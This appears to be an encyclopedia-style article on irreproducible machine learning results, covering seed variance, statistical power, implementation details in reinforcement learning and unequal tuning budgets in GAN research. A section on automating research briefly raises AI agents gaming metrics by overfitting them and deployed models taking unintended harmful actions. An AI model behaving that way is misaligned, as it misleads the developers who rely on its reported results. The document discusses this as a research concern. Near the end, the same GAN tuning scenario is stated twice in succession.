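# Irreproducible results and benchmark overfitting in machine learning capabilities research

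## How a machine learning gain is measured, and who says it is easy to check

Capabilities research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems perform better, as opposed to safer or better understood. Most of it consists of experiments in machine learning, in which a program learns a skill from examples instead of hand-written rules. Researchers change something about a model's design or training, compare the changed version with an existing one, and publish the difference in score. A published result is irreproducible when other researchers repeat the experiment, or rebuild the method from its description, and do not get the same gain. Benchmark overfitting occurs when researchers, over many attempts, fit their choices to one standard test and the resulting gain does not carry over to new data.

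*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 survey papers from computer vision, language processing, recommender systems, reinforcement learning and other areas, and found similar evaluation failures in each area.

Researchers usually measure a machine learning gain with a benchmark, a fixed dataset with a rule for scoring answers, and treat the score as a sign of progress on some broader task. The practice spread in the 1980s through a public collection of datasets at the University of California, Irvine, and through challenges sponsored by two US government agencies, DARPA and NIST. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes it as the "iron rule" of machine learning that a new method is justified largely by outperforming the best existing one on a relevant benchmark. In a typical capabilities paper, researchers therefore report that their new method scores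 higher than a baseline, the existing method they compare it against.

### An invented comparison

Suppose a team wants to improve a program that sorts small photographs into ten categories, such as frogs, trucks and ships. The program is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The team divides 60,000 correctly labeled photographs into three parts. The training procedure uses the training set, 45,000 photographs, to adjust the weights. The team uses the validation set, 5,000 photographs kept out of training, to choose settings. The remaining 10,000 form the test set, which is meant only for the final score.

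These settings are hyperparameters, which a person or a search program fixes before training starts. The learning rate, for example, controls how far the weights move at each adjustment. For its new method, the team trains a network with each of 40 combinations of hyperparameters and keeps the combination with the highest validation score. For the baseline, it uses only the settings from the paper that introduced the baseline. A method's tuning budget is the number of combinations tried for it, or the compute used to try them. Here the budget is 40 for the new method and 1 for the baseline.

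Each training run also involves chance, because the weights start at random values and the photographs come in random order. A number called the random seed determines both, so a different seed gives a slightly different network even when nothing else changes. The team runs each method once, with one seed.

On the test set, the baseline labels 94.2% of the photographs correctly and the new method 94.6%. The team publishes a gain of 0.4 percentage points, or 40 photographs out of 10,000. A reader might ask whether the number went up, whether the new method caused the increase, and whether the gain will appear on other data and tasks, and each of these questions needs different evidence.

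### Did the number go up?

The team wants to claim that its method scores higher in general, but a single run of each method, scoring 94.6 against 94.2, is weak evidence for that. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, trained three kinds of image network on three datasets, 50 times for each combination. The standard deviation between runs of the same network on the same data, which measures their typical spread, ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 percentage points across the combinations.

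If the spread in the invented case is 0.3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.42 points (0.3 times the square root of 2). If the two methods were equally good, the new one would still come out ahead by 0.4 points or more about once in six tries. The chance of this would be about one in three with the largest spread in Huang's range and less than one in fifty with the smallest.

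More runs reduce the uncertainty and raise an experiment's statistical power, the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. For two methods with the same spread *s* and *n* runs each, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power, at the conventional 5% error rate, is roughly 2.8 × *s* × √(2/*n*). With three runs each and a spread of 0.3, that is about 0.7 points, so the experiment would often miss a true gain of 0.4. The team would need about nine runs of each method to detect that gain with 80% power.

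Seeds are only one source of chance. The 10,000 test photographs are a sample, and another 10,000 would give another score. At 94% accuracy, the binomial standard error from this sampling is about 0.2 points, although part of it cancels when both methods are tested on the same photographs. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured the sources of variance on five tasks, randomizing each source 200 times while holding the others fixed. Resampling the data produced the most variance. The starting weights generally produced less than half as much, and the hyperparameter search produced about as much as the starting weights. A team that varies only the seed will therefore understate its uncertainty. The total variance was of the same order of magnitude as the gains between successive records on public leaderboards.

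They recommend accepting the new method only if it has a high enough probability of beating the old one in a single run, rather than judging by the difference in averages. In the invented case, the baseline would still win about one paired run in six even if the true gain is the full 0.4 points.

### Did the new method cause it?

Suppose the team repeats everything with ten seeds and the gap stays at 0.4 points. The team still does not know why the new method scored higher, because it tried 40 settings for that method and only one for the baseline. If a second team also tries 40 settings for the baseline and the baseline's score rises to 94.5%, then three quarters of the published gain came from tuning, and the new method accounts for 0.1 points. Extra seeds would not have exposed this, because they only make the unfair comparison more precise.

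König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, write the quantity that researchers want as a causal effect. Let ψ be a training recipe, that is, everything that the researchers control about training, and let *a* be one change to it. With *y* as the score, the effect of the change is

τ(*a*, *y*; ψ) = E[*y*(*a*) | ψ] − E[*y*(∅) | ψ],

the average score with the change minus the average score without it, when the rest of the recipe stays the same. In the invented paper the rest of the recipe did not stay the same. König and colleagues borrow names for such faults from the social sciences. Statistical validity concerns whether an estimate is reliable given a finite, noisy sample. Internal validity concerns whether a reliable estimate reflects a genuine cause.

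Two recipes that differ by more than the advertised change most often differ in tuning, but they can also differ in small details of code. Liao and colleagues give an example from machine translation, where researchers score systems with BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Unreported choices in how to compute BLEU can change a system's score by as much as 1.8 points, while the gap between first and second place on one leaderboard was 0.14. In image recognition, a collection of training tricks raised the accuracy of an older network, ResNet-50, by four percentage points in 2018, past newer designs that were supposed to be better. A researcher who had used the tricks on a new design but not on the ResNet-50 it was compared with would have attributed the gain from the tricks to the design.

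The cause of a gain is even harder to identify when nobody runs a controlled experiment, which is common for large language models because training them is so expensive. Newer model families need far less computation than older ones to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures could be the reason, but König and colleagues point out that developers have, over the same years, increasingly chosen training data to resemble the benchmarks. Because architecture and data changed together, the trend alone is not enough to separate their effects.

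### Will the gain appear on other data and tasks?

Even a real gain with a known cause may not hold on new photographs, including ones from the same source. The team chose its settings on the validation set so that the test score would stay unbiased. If it had published the best test score among all 40 networks, luck would have inflated the result. When 40 runs are equally good on average and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the highest is typically about 0.65 points above the average. Repeatedly choosing among methods by their scores on the same test set is called test-set reuse, and a whole field can do it without any one team misbehaving. Fleuret, in *Proper evaluation protocols*, tells his students that thousands of researchers have used some datasets over millions of experiments, so the field collectively skips validation and goes from training to test to paper.

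Researchers measure gains on what Liao and colleagues call a learning problem, which is one dataset with one metric, but they usually want to make claims about a task such as "image classification", an abstract description that many datasets try to represent. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed on several widely used benchmark collections that the relative performance of methods can change significantly with the choice of tasks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that image recognition models keep much the same ranking from one dataset to another, although their accuracy figures do not carry over. The essay warns against expecting this stability from benchmarks that combine many language tasks, where adding some weak models to the list can reorder the strongest ones.

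An AI company can often afford to train its largest model only once, so it tests ideas on small models and extrapolates. König and colleagues count this as a matter of external validity, which is whether an effect holds for the recipe that researchers care about. The extrapolation sometimes works very well. One group accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters (its adjustable weights) from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Other groups found that such predictions hold only while the mix of training data stays the same. Experiments on small models can't show whether a prediction will hold at larger scale, so someone has to pay for larger runs to find out.

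König and colleagues add construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. This would matter for the invented team if its real aim were, say, a camera that recognizes animals at night, and the ten categories of daytime photographs were only a stand-in. Construct validity belongs with the question of whether the gain holds on other data and tasks, because the remedy for both is to measure the gain where it is supposed to matter.

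### The view that capabilities research is easy to check

Several writers on AI safety contrast capabilities research with alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. They argue that capabilities work is easy to check because its goals are scores.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, write in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that the properties capabilities researchers target are "generally easy to measure, resulting in tight feedback loops". Researchers train a model, evaluate it on a benchmark, update the training process and repeat. In alignment, the signal that matters is whether a deployed model takes a harmful action its developers did not intend, and nobody can safely collect that signal from a very capable system. Researchers instead measure substitutes, such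 as tests of honesty, and have to judge how much these reveal. Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which experts may reasonably disagree. In crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, success is verifiable.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), draws a finer division, into three kinds of research according to how people evaluate them:

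- **Number-go-up.** The main question is whether a crisp, quantitative metric improved. His standard example is the error a model makes when it predicts internet text.
- **Normal science.** People ask whether an experiment was interesting and well run, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what new predictions it makes. Carlsmith puts biology and physics here, and also mathematics, because its methods of checking are strong.
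- **Conceptual research.** Neither experiment nor formal proof is available when someone has to evaluate the work, so people can only think and argue about it. Philosophy and futurism are his main cases.

Carlsmith classifies research by how its results can be checked, whatever talent the work demands. He does not count relativity as conceptual research, though it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could test it. Capabilities research, he writes, "famously has a lot of" number-go-up and some normal science. He also places much of alignment research in normal science, and worries about evaluation only in the conceptual part. He says that he is not a capabilities researcher and is giving an impression. So neither he nor Bowkis and colleagues claim that every capabilities result is easy to check, and others dispute even the claim that such results generally are. The forum post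 *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* grants that "line go up" is easy to see, but objects that the important question is which line goes up.

The view that machine learning gains are easy to check matters because people plan to hand research over to AI systems. Carlsmith explains that if developers can evaluate a kind of work, they can train a system directly on the evaluation, and even without such training they can try things, see which ones worked and improve. A field with easy, reliable checks should therefore automate early. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in 2026 that automated research is already practical on problems whose outcomes a program can grade, and that the bottleneck is finding metrics that AI agents can raise without overfitting.

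If capabilities research passes that bar and alignment research does not, AI systems could speed up the building of more powerful AI while safety work still waits on slow and scarce human researchers. Carlsmith calls that combination a recipe for disaster unless developers hold back or little safety work turns out to be needed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats whether automation accelerates capabilities more than safety as an open empirical question, and proposes metrics that companies could track to answer it. If capabilities results are also hard to check, that would slow the automation of capabilities research too, and developers would have a commercial reason to solve the problem. This reassures Carlsmith only somewhat, because a mistaken capabilities result usually leads to a failed training run and another attempt, while a mistaken safety result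 may not leave room for another attempt.

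## Random seeds in deep reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It observes a situation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. It then adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. Researchers have trained such agents to play Go and Atari video games and to control simulated robots.

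Scores vary a lot between runs because the agent produces its own training data, whereas every run of the photograph sorter in the previous section learns from the same 45,000 photographs. Two agents with different starting weights try different actions, reach different situations and learn from those, so a small early difference can grow into a large one. The random actions an agent takes to explore add more variation, and often the environment does too. Despite this variation, researchers commonly judged an algorithm by its average score over a few runs, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) noted.

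### Ten runs of one algorithm

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, tested how much two averages can differ by chance alone. They trained ten agents on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged figure learns to run, using TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a common algorithm that limits how far the policy can move at each update. The agents had identical hyperparameters but different random seeds. The researchers split them at random into two groups of five and averaged each group's results. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread inside each group, gave a p-value of 0.0016. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large when no true difference exists, and researchers conventionally call a result significant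 when it is below 0.05.

This was only one of 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so it shows that such a gap can arise but gives little indication of how often. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) took 42 runs of another algorithm, DDPG, on the same task, repeatedly drew two groups from them, and counted how often a test wrongly found a difference between the groups. With five runs per group, this happened slightly more than 5% of the time with Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have unequal spreads, and about 10% of the time with the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing samples from the observed scores. In the paper's opening example, two copies of DDPG with five seeds each differed at p = 0.031.

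Researchers who compare algorithms using five seeds and a suitable test seldom mistake identical algorithms for different ones, but few papers in the field used any test. Henderson and colleagues counted the runs behind the results in seven well-known papers. Four averaged three to five runs, and one used between three and nine. The other two averaged only the best two to five of a larger number of runs, which raises the score of any algorithm whose results vary widely between runs.

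### The power of five seeds

Five seeds per method are often too few to detect a real gain. Suppose that a new algorithm truly beats the old one by one standard deviation between runs. The t-test divides the observed gap by its standard error, *s*√(2/*N*), where *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *N* is the number of seeds per method. With five seeds, the result centers on 1/√(2/5), or about 1.58, but it has to exceed 2.31 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. Most such experiments therefore fail to detect the gain.

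Colas and colleagues give a formula for the probability of failure, β:

β = *F*(*t*<sub>α</sub> − *t*<sub>ε</sub>).

Here *t*<sub>α</sub> is the threshold (2.31), *t*<sub>ε</sub> is the center (1.58), and *F* gives the share of a t-distribution below a given value. The power, 1 − β, is about 25%. The formula is slightly simplified, and an exact calculation gives 29%. Ten seeds per method raise the power to 56%, and a team needs 17 per method to reach the conventional 80%. If the team decides beforehand to test only whether the new algorithm is better, the threshold is lower, so five seeds per method give 42% power and 14 are enough for 80%.

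Colas and colleagues compared two variants of DDPG that add random exploration in different ways. With five seeds each, the averages on HalfCheetah were 3,523 and 4,905, and Welch's test found no significant difference (p = 0.1). From the spread of the results, they calculated that they had a 51% chance of missing a true gap of that size with five seeds, and a 19% chance with ten. When they ran ten seeds, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

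They also measured a weakness in this procedure. A spread estimated from five runs is uncertain and, on average, too small. In one of their simulated cases, a team that underestimated the spread by 40% from its pilot runs would choose 7 seeds when it needed 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than most papers used for their final results.

### Why significant results from small experiments overstate the gain

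With five seeds per method and a typical estimate of the spread, the observed gap must be at least about 1.46 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The true gap in the example is 1 standard deviation, so an experiment can reach significance only if chance enlarges the observed gap or shrinks the estimated spread. Among experiments that reach significance, the average reported gap is about 1.7 standard deviations, roughly two thirds too large. With 17 seeds per method, most experiments reach significance without such luck, and the average significant gap falls to about 1.1 standard deviations.

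If authors publish mainly their significant results, the published gains will be too large even when every algorithm is a real improvement and nobody cheats. Later researchers will then find smaller gains. A second team that repeats the experiment with five seeds has only a 29% chance of finding a significant difference, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the gain wasn't real.

### The Atari 100k rankings

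Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, checked how small samples had affected results on Atari 100k, a popular benchmark. It tests how well an algorithm plays 26 Atari games after 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play. Researchers rescale the score on each game so that random play earns 0 and an average human earns 1, and usually report the median over the games. Most papers had used three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues ran five recent algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times each, and drew small samples from these runs to see what a typical paper would have reported.

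The medians published earlier were often well above or below the expected value. DER had scored lower than OTR in the published comparison, but over 100 runs it looked like the better of the two. The small-sample median also had a bias that differed between algorithms. SPR's score changed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, more than a third of its average lead of 0.08 over DrQ. Comparing SPR with itself could produce an apparent difference of 20% even with 100 runs on each side. Reliably detecting a true improvement of 25% with median scores took about 25 runs, and detecting one of 10% took about 100.

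CURL's reported lead over DER came from a difference in scoring, which extra seeds alone would not have corrected. CURL's developers scored it by taking a maximum over several evaluations, whereas the usual practice is to average the scores at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's procedure, its result was far above the published figure for CURL.

A hundred runs is more than most groups can afford. On the full Atari benchmark, five runs on each of more than 50 games take over 1,000 days of training on a single graphics processor. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for ways to get more out of three to ten runs. They recommend three tools:

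- **A confidence interval in place of a single number.** The researcher redraws runs at random, with repetition, separately for each game, recomputes the overall score, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recomputed scores form the interval.
- **A performance profile in place of a table of averages.** This is a curve that shows, for each possible score, the share of all runs that scored higher. A reader can see from it whether a few very high scores account for a good average.
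- **The interquartile mean in place of the median.** This is the average of the middle half of all the scores, pooled over runs and games. The median ignores a score of zero on almost half the games, and it also fluctuates more.

The first recommendation seems to conflict with Colas and colleagues' finding that the bootstrap is unreliable below 20 runs, but they tested it on a single task, while ten runs on 26 games supply 260 scores. With only three runs, Agarwal and colleagues' intervals were also too narrow. The two groups disagree about significance tests. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test with a threshold stricter than 0.05, while Agarwal and colleagues advise against a yes-or-no verdict and prefer to report the size of the gain with its uncertainty.

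Agarwal and colleagues found similar problems when they applied these tools to other benchmarks. On a set of simulated control tasks from DeepMind, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones their authors claimed to have improved on. On Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated games, they estimated the probability that a claimed improvement would beat its predecessor in a run on a randomly chosen game. For several algorithms, this probability was only 50 to 70%, where 50% means no difference. A 60% probability could still reflect a real gain, but a much less dependable one than average scores suggest.

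They also reject others' proposal that everyone use the same fixed seeds. A result that holds for one list of seeds may not hold for another, and some algorithms may happen to do well on the chosen list.

### Code, network size and reward scale

Even a gain that holds across many seeds may not come from the idea described in the paper, because two programs for the same algorithm can score very differently. Henderson and colleagues ran three existing implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah, with the same network and settings matched as closely as possible. They averaged 1,939, 834 and 205. Three implementations of DDPG averaged 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573. The settings did not match exactly, and in a supplementary comparison two of the TRPO programs trained on larger batches than the third. Still, a researcher who used one of these programs as a baseline would have had little warning that another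 would score several times higher.

Network size mattered as much, and it affected different algorithms in opposite ways. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a successor to TRPO, scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah when its policy network had two layers of 64 units, but −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300 units. The same enlargement raised the score of the best DDPG implementation from 4,198 to 5,579. DDPG led PPO at both sizes, but the margin depended mostly on network size, which is unrelated to the difference between the algorithms.

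Henderson and colleagues also multiplied all rewards by a constant, as several papers had done to help DDPG learn. In one configuration on HalfCheetah, constants below 0.01 stopped the agent from learning. The best constant varied from task to task, so no single value gives a fair baseline. Algorithm rankings varied by task as well. DDPG had the highest average of four algorithms on HalfCheetah and the lowest on Swimmer, where TRPO scored about seven times as high.

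### Where PPO's advantage came from

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, asked how much of a well-known gain came from details of the code. PPO had replaced TRPO as a standard algorithm, and researchers credited one idea for its higher scores. Both algorithms estimate how to change the policy to earn more reward, and such an estimate is trustworthy only near the current policy. TRPO enforces a limit on the average difference between the old policy and the new one. PPO instead "clips" its objective:

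maximize E[min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*)].

Here ρ is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old policy, *A* is an estimate of how much better than average the action is, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Once ρ has moved beyond 1 ± ε in the direction that increases the objective, moving it further doesn't increase the objective any more.

The standard PPO implementation also included nine changes that its paper barely mentioned or left out, and that the TRPO implementations lacked. For example, it divided rewards by a running estimate of their spread, used a particular scheme to set the starting weights, and lowered the learning rate during training on some tasks. Engstrom and colleagues wrote versions of both algorithms with and without these changes and trained at least 80 agents for each estimate, so chance has little influence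 on their averages.

| Algorithm | Code details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | included | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | left out | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | included | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | left out | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The usual comparison was between the first and last rows, and there PPO outscored TRPO on all three simulated walking tasks. When TRPO received the same kind of details, PPO's lead fell by about half on Walker2d and by nine tenths on Hopper, and TRPO led by 224 points on Humanoid. When neither algorithm had the details, their scores differed by less than 100 points on every task.

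Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the details mattered more than the choice of algorithm, and the table supports this. Their further claim, that the core algorithm made no significant difference once the details were held fixed, is somewhat too strong. The 95% intervals for the two fully equipped algorithms don't overlap on Walker2d or Humanoid, although PPO leads on the first and TRPO on the second. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because they searched for the best combination of details for TRPO but took PPO's from the existing program. TRPO's lead on Humanoid may therefore be partly due to extra tuning.

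Clipping contributed less to PPO's performance than researchers had assumed. PPO without clipping but with tuned code details matched full PPO on Humanoid, came close on Hopper and fell clearly short on Walker2d. On all three tasks it beat PPO with clipping but without the code details. Clipping also did not keep ρ within its intended range during training.

A larger follow-up, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), covered more than 250,000 experiments on such choices in five environments. It found that the distribution of an agent's actions at the very start of training was surprisingly important. The lesson has since reached teaching material. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the implementation as part of the algorithm and lists the details of PPO that readers need to get right.

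### Image and language research

Bouthillier and colleagues used their variance measurements, which come from image, language and biological tasks, to simulate how researchers draw conclusions from noisy scores. Comparing one run of each method produced false improvements about 10% of the time. It also missed about 75% of the improvements they counted as meaningful, where the better method scores higher in at least three runs out of four. The test they recommend, based on how often one method beats the other, reduced these rates to about 5% and 30%.

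They found, too, that varying only the starting weights soon stops helping. Suppose a team tunes its hyperparameters once and then trains *k* times with new weights. All *k* runs share the same tuning and the same division of the data, and any luck in those choices affects every run. If *V* is the variance of one run and ρ now stands for the average correlation between runs, the variance of the average is

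*V*/*k* + ((*k* − 1)/*k*) ρ*V*.

The first term shrinks as *k* grows, but the second approaches ρ*V*. On the task where this common practice worked best, up to 100 runs with newly initialized weights were equivalent to about two fully independent repetitions, each with its own data split and hyperparameter search. When the team also varied the data split, the data order and the other random choices, the runs were equivalent to between two and 100 independent repetitions, depending on the task. A hundred of these runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 fully independent repetitions.

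In language research, small test sets cause low statistical power even without variation between seeds. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, examined GLUE, then the standard benchmark of language tasks. For each task they estimated the smallest gain over the best model that a test would detect with 80% power, and compared it with the gains papers had claimed. On MRPC, where a model judges whether two sentences mean the same, the test set has 1,725 examples and the smallest detectable gain was 1.62 percentage points. The average claimed gain was 0.63. Two other tasks with small test sets had the same problem, and the remaining GLUE tasks had enough examples to detect gains of the usual size.

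Most of the papers had reported no significance test on the test set, so Card and colleagues used the other published comparisons to estimate each claim's power and significance. Only 46% of the comparisons would have had adequate power, and about 51% would have been significant. These figures are approximate because the systems' individual answers were mostly unavailable and the estimates rest on a statistical model of how often two systems agree.

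Card and colleagues illustrate the overstatement with an example in which 65% of all people prefer system B to system A. A survey of 25 people then has a power of about 30%, close to that of the five-seed experiment above. At least 18 of the 25 must choose B for a significant result in B's favor, so every such survey reports a preference of 72% or more.

### Reporting practice in 2025 and 2026

Agarwal and colleagues released free software for computing their uncertainty intervals. In the 2021 checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, authors state whether their paper reports error bars. Error bars from three runs meet this request but may be too narrow. Researchers are still studying variation between runs, as in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

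The same weakness also affects reinforcement learning for language models, which a later section covers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, reports a standard deviation of about five percentage points between seeds. With that spread, a team needs 16 seeds per method to establish a gain of five points, 44 for three points and about 99 for two. The first figure is for a gain of one standard deviation, as before, but uses a rounder formula. According to the guide, a great many published results are two-point gains, and "Almost nobody runs a hundred seeds." This is one guide's impression, not a count of papers, but the arithmetic holds for any team with a similar spread.

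Such a team would have to train about 200 models to support a claim of a two-point gain. Agarwal and colleagues doubted that cheaper computing would solve the problem, since newer benchmarks also require more computation per run.

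## Tuning budgets in research on generative adversarial networks

Extra seeds cannot correct for unequal tuning budgets. The best-documented case of unequal tuning involves generative adversarial networks (GANs), a family of image generators that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. By 2017 researchers had proposed many variants, and it was hard to tell which were better.

A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two apart and the generator to produce images that the discriminator rates as real. This process is unstable and sometimes breaks down altogether. The generator can also end up producing only a few kinds of image, a failure called mode collapse.

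A generated face has no correct answer to check against, so researchers usually score GANs with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They feed real and generated images to Inception, an existing image-recognition network, and record its internal features for each image. They then summarize each set of features by its average μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together, and compute

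FID = ‖μ<sub>r</sub> − μ<sub>g</sub>‖² + Tr(Σ<sub>r</sub> + Σ<sub>g</sub> − 2(Σ<sub>r</sub>Σ<sub>g</sub>)<sup>1/2</sup>).

The subscripts stand for real and generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better. FID gets worse when a generator leaves out whole kinds of image, but a program that stored and replayed the training images would score almost perfectly.

### Seven GANs with equal budgets

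*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven GANs and a variational autoencoder (VAE), an older kind of generator, under one protocol. The GANs differ mainly in their loss functions, the quantities that the generator and discriminator are trained to minimize. Goodfellow's original paper contained two versions of the generator's loss. If *D*(*G*(*z*)) is the discriminator's estimate that a generated image is real, the minimax generator minimizes E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))], while the non-saturating generator maximizes E[log *D*(*G*(*z*))]. Both reward fooling the discriminator, but the non-saturating version gives the generator a stronger signal to learn from. Several later variants add a gradient penalty, which controls how sharply the discriminator's output changes with small changes to the image.

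The researchers used four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) and celebrity faces (CelebA). All the GANs shared one network architecture, except BEGAN, whose design requires a different discriminator. For each method on each dataset, the team drew 100 hyperparameter settings at random from wide ranges, trained a model with each, and kept the setting with the lowest FID. They then retrained that winner 50 times with new seeds. Reproducing the experiments would take about 6.85 years on a single graphics processor. These are the average scores over the retrained models, leaving out outlier runs:

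| Method | Main feature | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM GAN | Original minimax loss | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| NS GAN | Original non-saturating loss | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| LSGAN | Squared-error loss | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| WGAN | Unbounded discriminator score, clipped weights | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN GP | WGAN with a gradient penalty instead of clipping | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
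| DRAGAN | Gradient penalty near the real images | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
| BEGAN | Discriminator that reconstructs images | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |
| VAE | Not a GAN | 23.8 | 58.7 | 155.7 | 85.7 |

No method came first on every dataset. WGAN GP had the best score on CelebA and the worst of any GAN on MNIST.

Tuning made a larger difference than the choice of GAN. When Lucic and colleagues trained WGAN on CIFAR-10 with its recommended hyperparameters, it scored 154.5, and the hyperparameter search lowered this to 55.2. After tuning, only 32 points separated the best GAN from the worst on that dataset. Someone who used WGAN with its recommended settings as a baseline could therefore have reported a large gain for any other GAN in the table. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the recommended settings, because these GANs were not designed for the shared architecture.

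### How the ranking changed with the budget

Lucic and colleagues also estimated what a team with a smaller budget would have found. For a budget of *k* settings, they drew *k* of the 100 scores at random, kept the lowest, and repeated this 5,000 times. At small budgets, the results varied so much that the researchers considered statistically significant comparisons impossible. A method that scored worse than another at the same budget could beat it if given a larger budget. They concluded that differences between algorithms matter less as the budget grows, and that researchers should report the distribution of scores at each budget instead of the single best score.

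They also found no evidence that any tested variant consistently outperformed the original non-saturating GAN. Their table fits this conclusion only loosely, since WGAN has a lower average on all four datasets. The difference is a negligible 0.1 on MNIST but almost 14 points on CelebA, and with 50 retrained models on each side, luck with seeds cannot explain the CelebA gap. Luck in the hyperparameter search could explain part of it, because all 50 models used the setting found by a single search, and another 100 draws might have found a better setting for the non-saturating GAN.

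Two other experiments favor the older method more clearly. In the first, the team narrowed the search ranges using results from Fashion-MNIST and tried 50 settings per method on each dataset. The ranges for the non-saturating GAN carried over well to the other datasets, while WGAN was more sensitive to the change. The second used a dataset of gray triangles. A program can calculate how far a generated image is from a true triangle, so the team could measure both how many generated images were good triangles and how much of the real variety the generator could reproduce. The non-saturating GAN and WGAN both did well, and many of the other methods did poorly. WGAN may well be the better choice for a team that can run 100 trials on each new dataset, but the evidence for a general advantage is weak.

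### The expected best of *n* trials

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, replaced the repeated drawing with a formula. Suppose that higher scores are better and that a team tries *n* settings chosen at random. The best of the *n* scores is at most *v* only if every one of them is at most *v*. If a single trial has probability *F*(*v*) of scoring at most *v*, the probability for all *n* is *F*(*v*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A team that has run *B* trials, with scores *v*<sub>1</sub> ≤ … ≤ *v*<sub>*B*</sub>, can estimate *F* from them, which gives

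E[best of *n*] ≈ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *v*<sub>*i*</sub> [(*i*/*B*)<sup>*n*</sup> − ((*i* − 1)/*B*)<sup>*n*</sup>].

The bracket is the estimated probability that the *i*-th score is the best of *n* draws. With four trials that scored 90, 92, 93 and 95, the formula gives 92.5, the plain average, for *n* = 1. For *n* = 2, the weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, which give 93.5. The calculation needs no new experiments because the team already ran these trials while tuning. For FID, where lower is better, the same reasoning applies with the order reversed.

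Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimate is slightly too low on average. The formula assumes the *n* trials are drawn with replacement, so the same trial can count twice. Averaging the better score over the six possible pairs of different trials instead gives 93.8 for *n* = 2. In one simulation with 25 trials per method, the formula's error caused two text classifiers to be ranked in the wrong order. Tang and colleagues also tested the bootstrap, the resampling method behind Lucic and colleagues' budget curves. With 50 trials, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time at *n* = 20. The uncertainty bands on those curves may therefore be unreliable, especially at larger budgets.

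### A false gain from 100 trials against 10

Suppose that two GANs are equally good, in that a randomly chosen setting gives either of them an FID from the same normal distribution, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. A team tries 100 settings for its new GAN and 10 for the baseline.

Suppose a team tunes a baseline with 10 runs and its new GAN with 100, and both methods' FID scores are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, calculate that the expected best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is 1.54 standard deviations from the mean, and the same integral gives 2.51 for 100 draws. The baseline's best FID will be about 44.6 and the new GAN's about 34.9. The team can report that its method cuts FID by more than a fifth, although the two methods are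 equally good.

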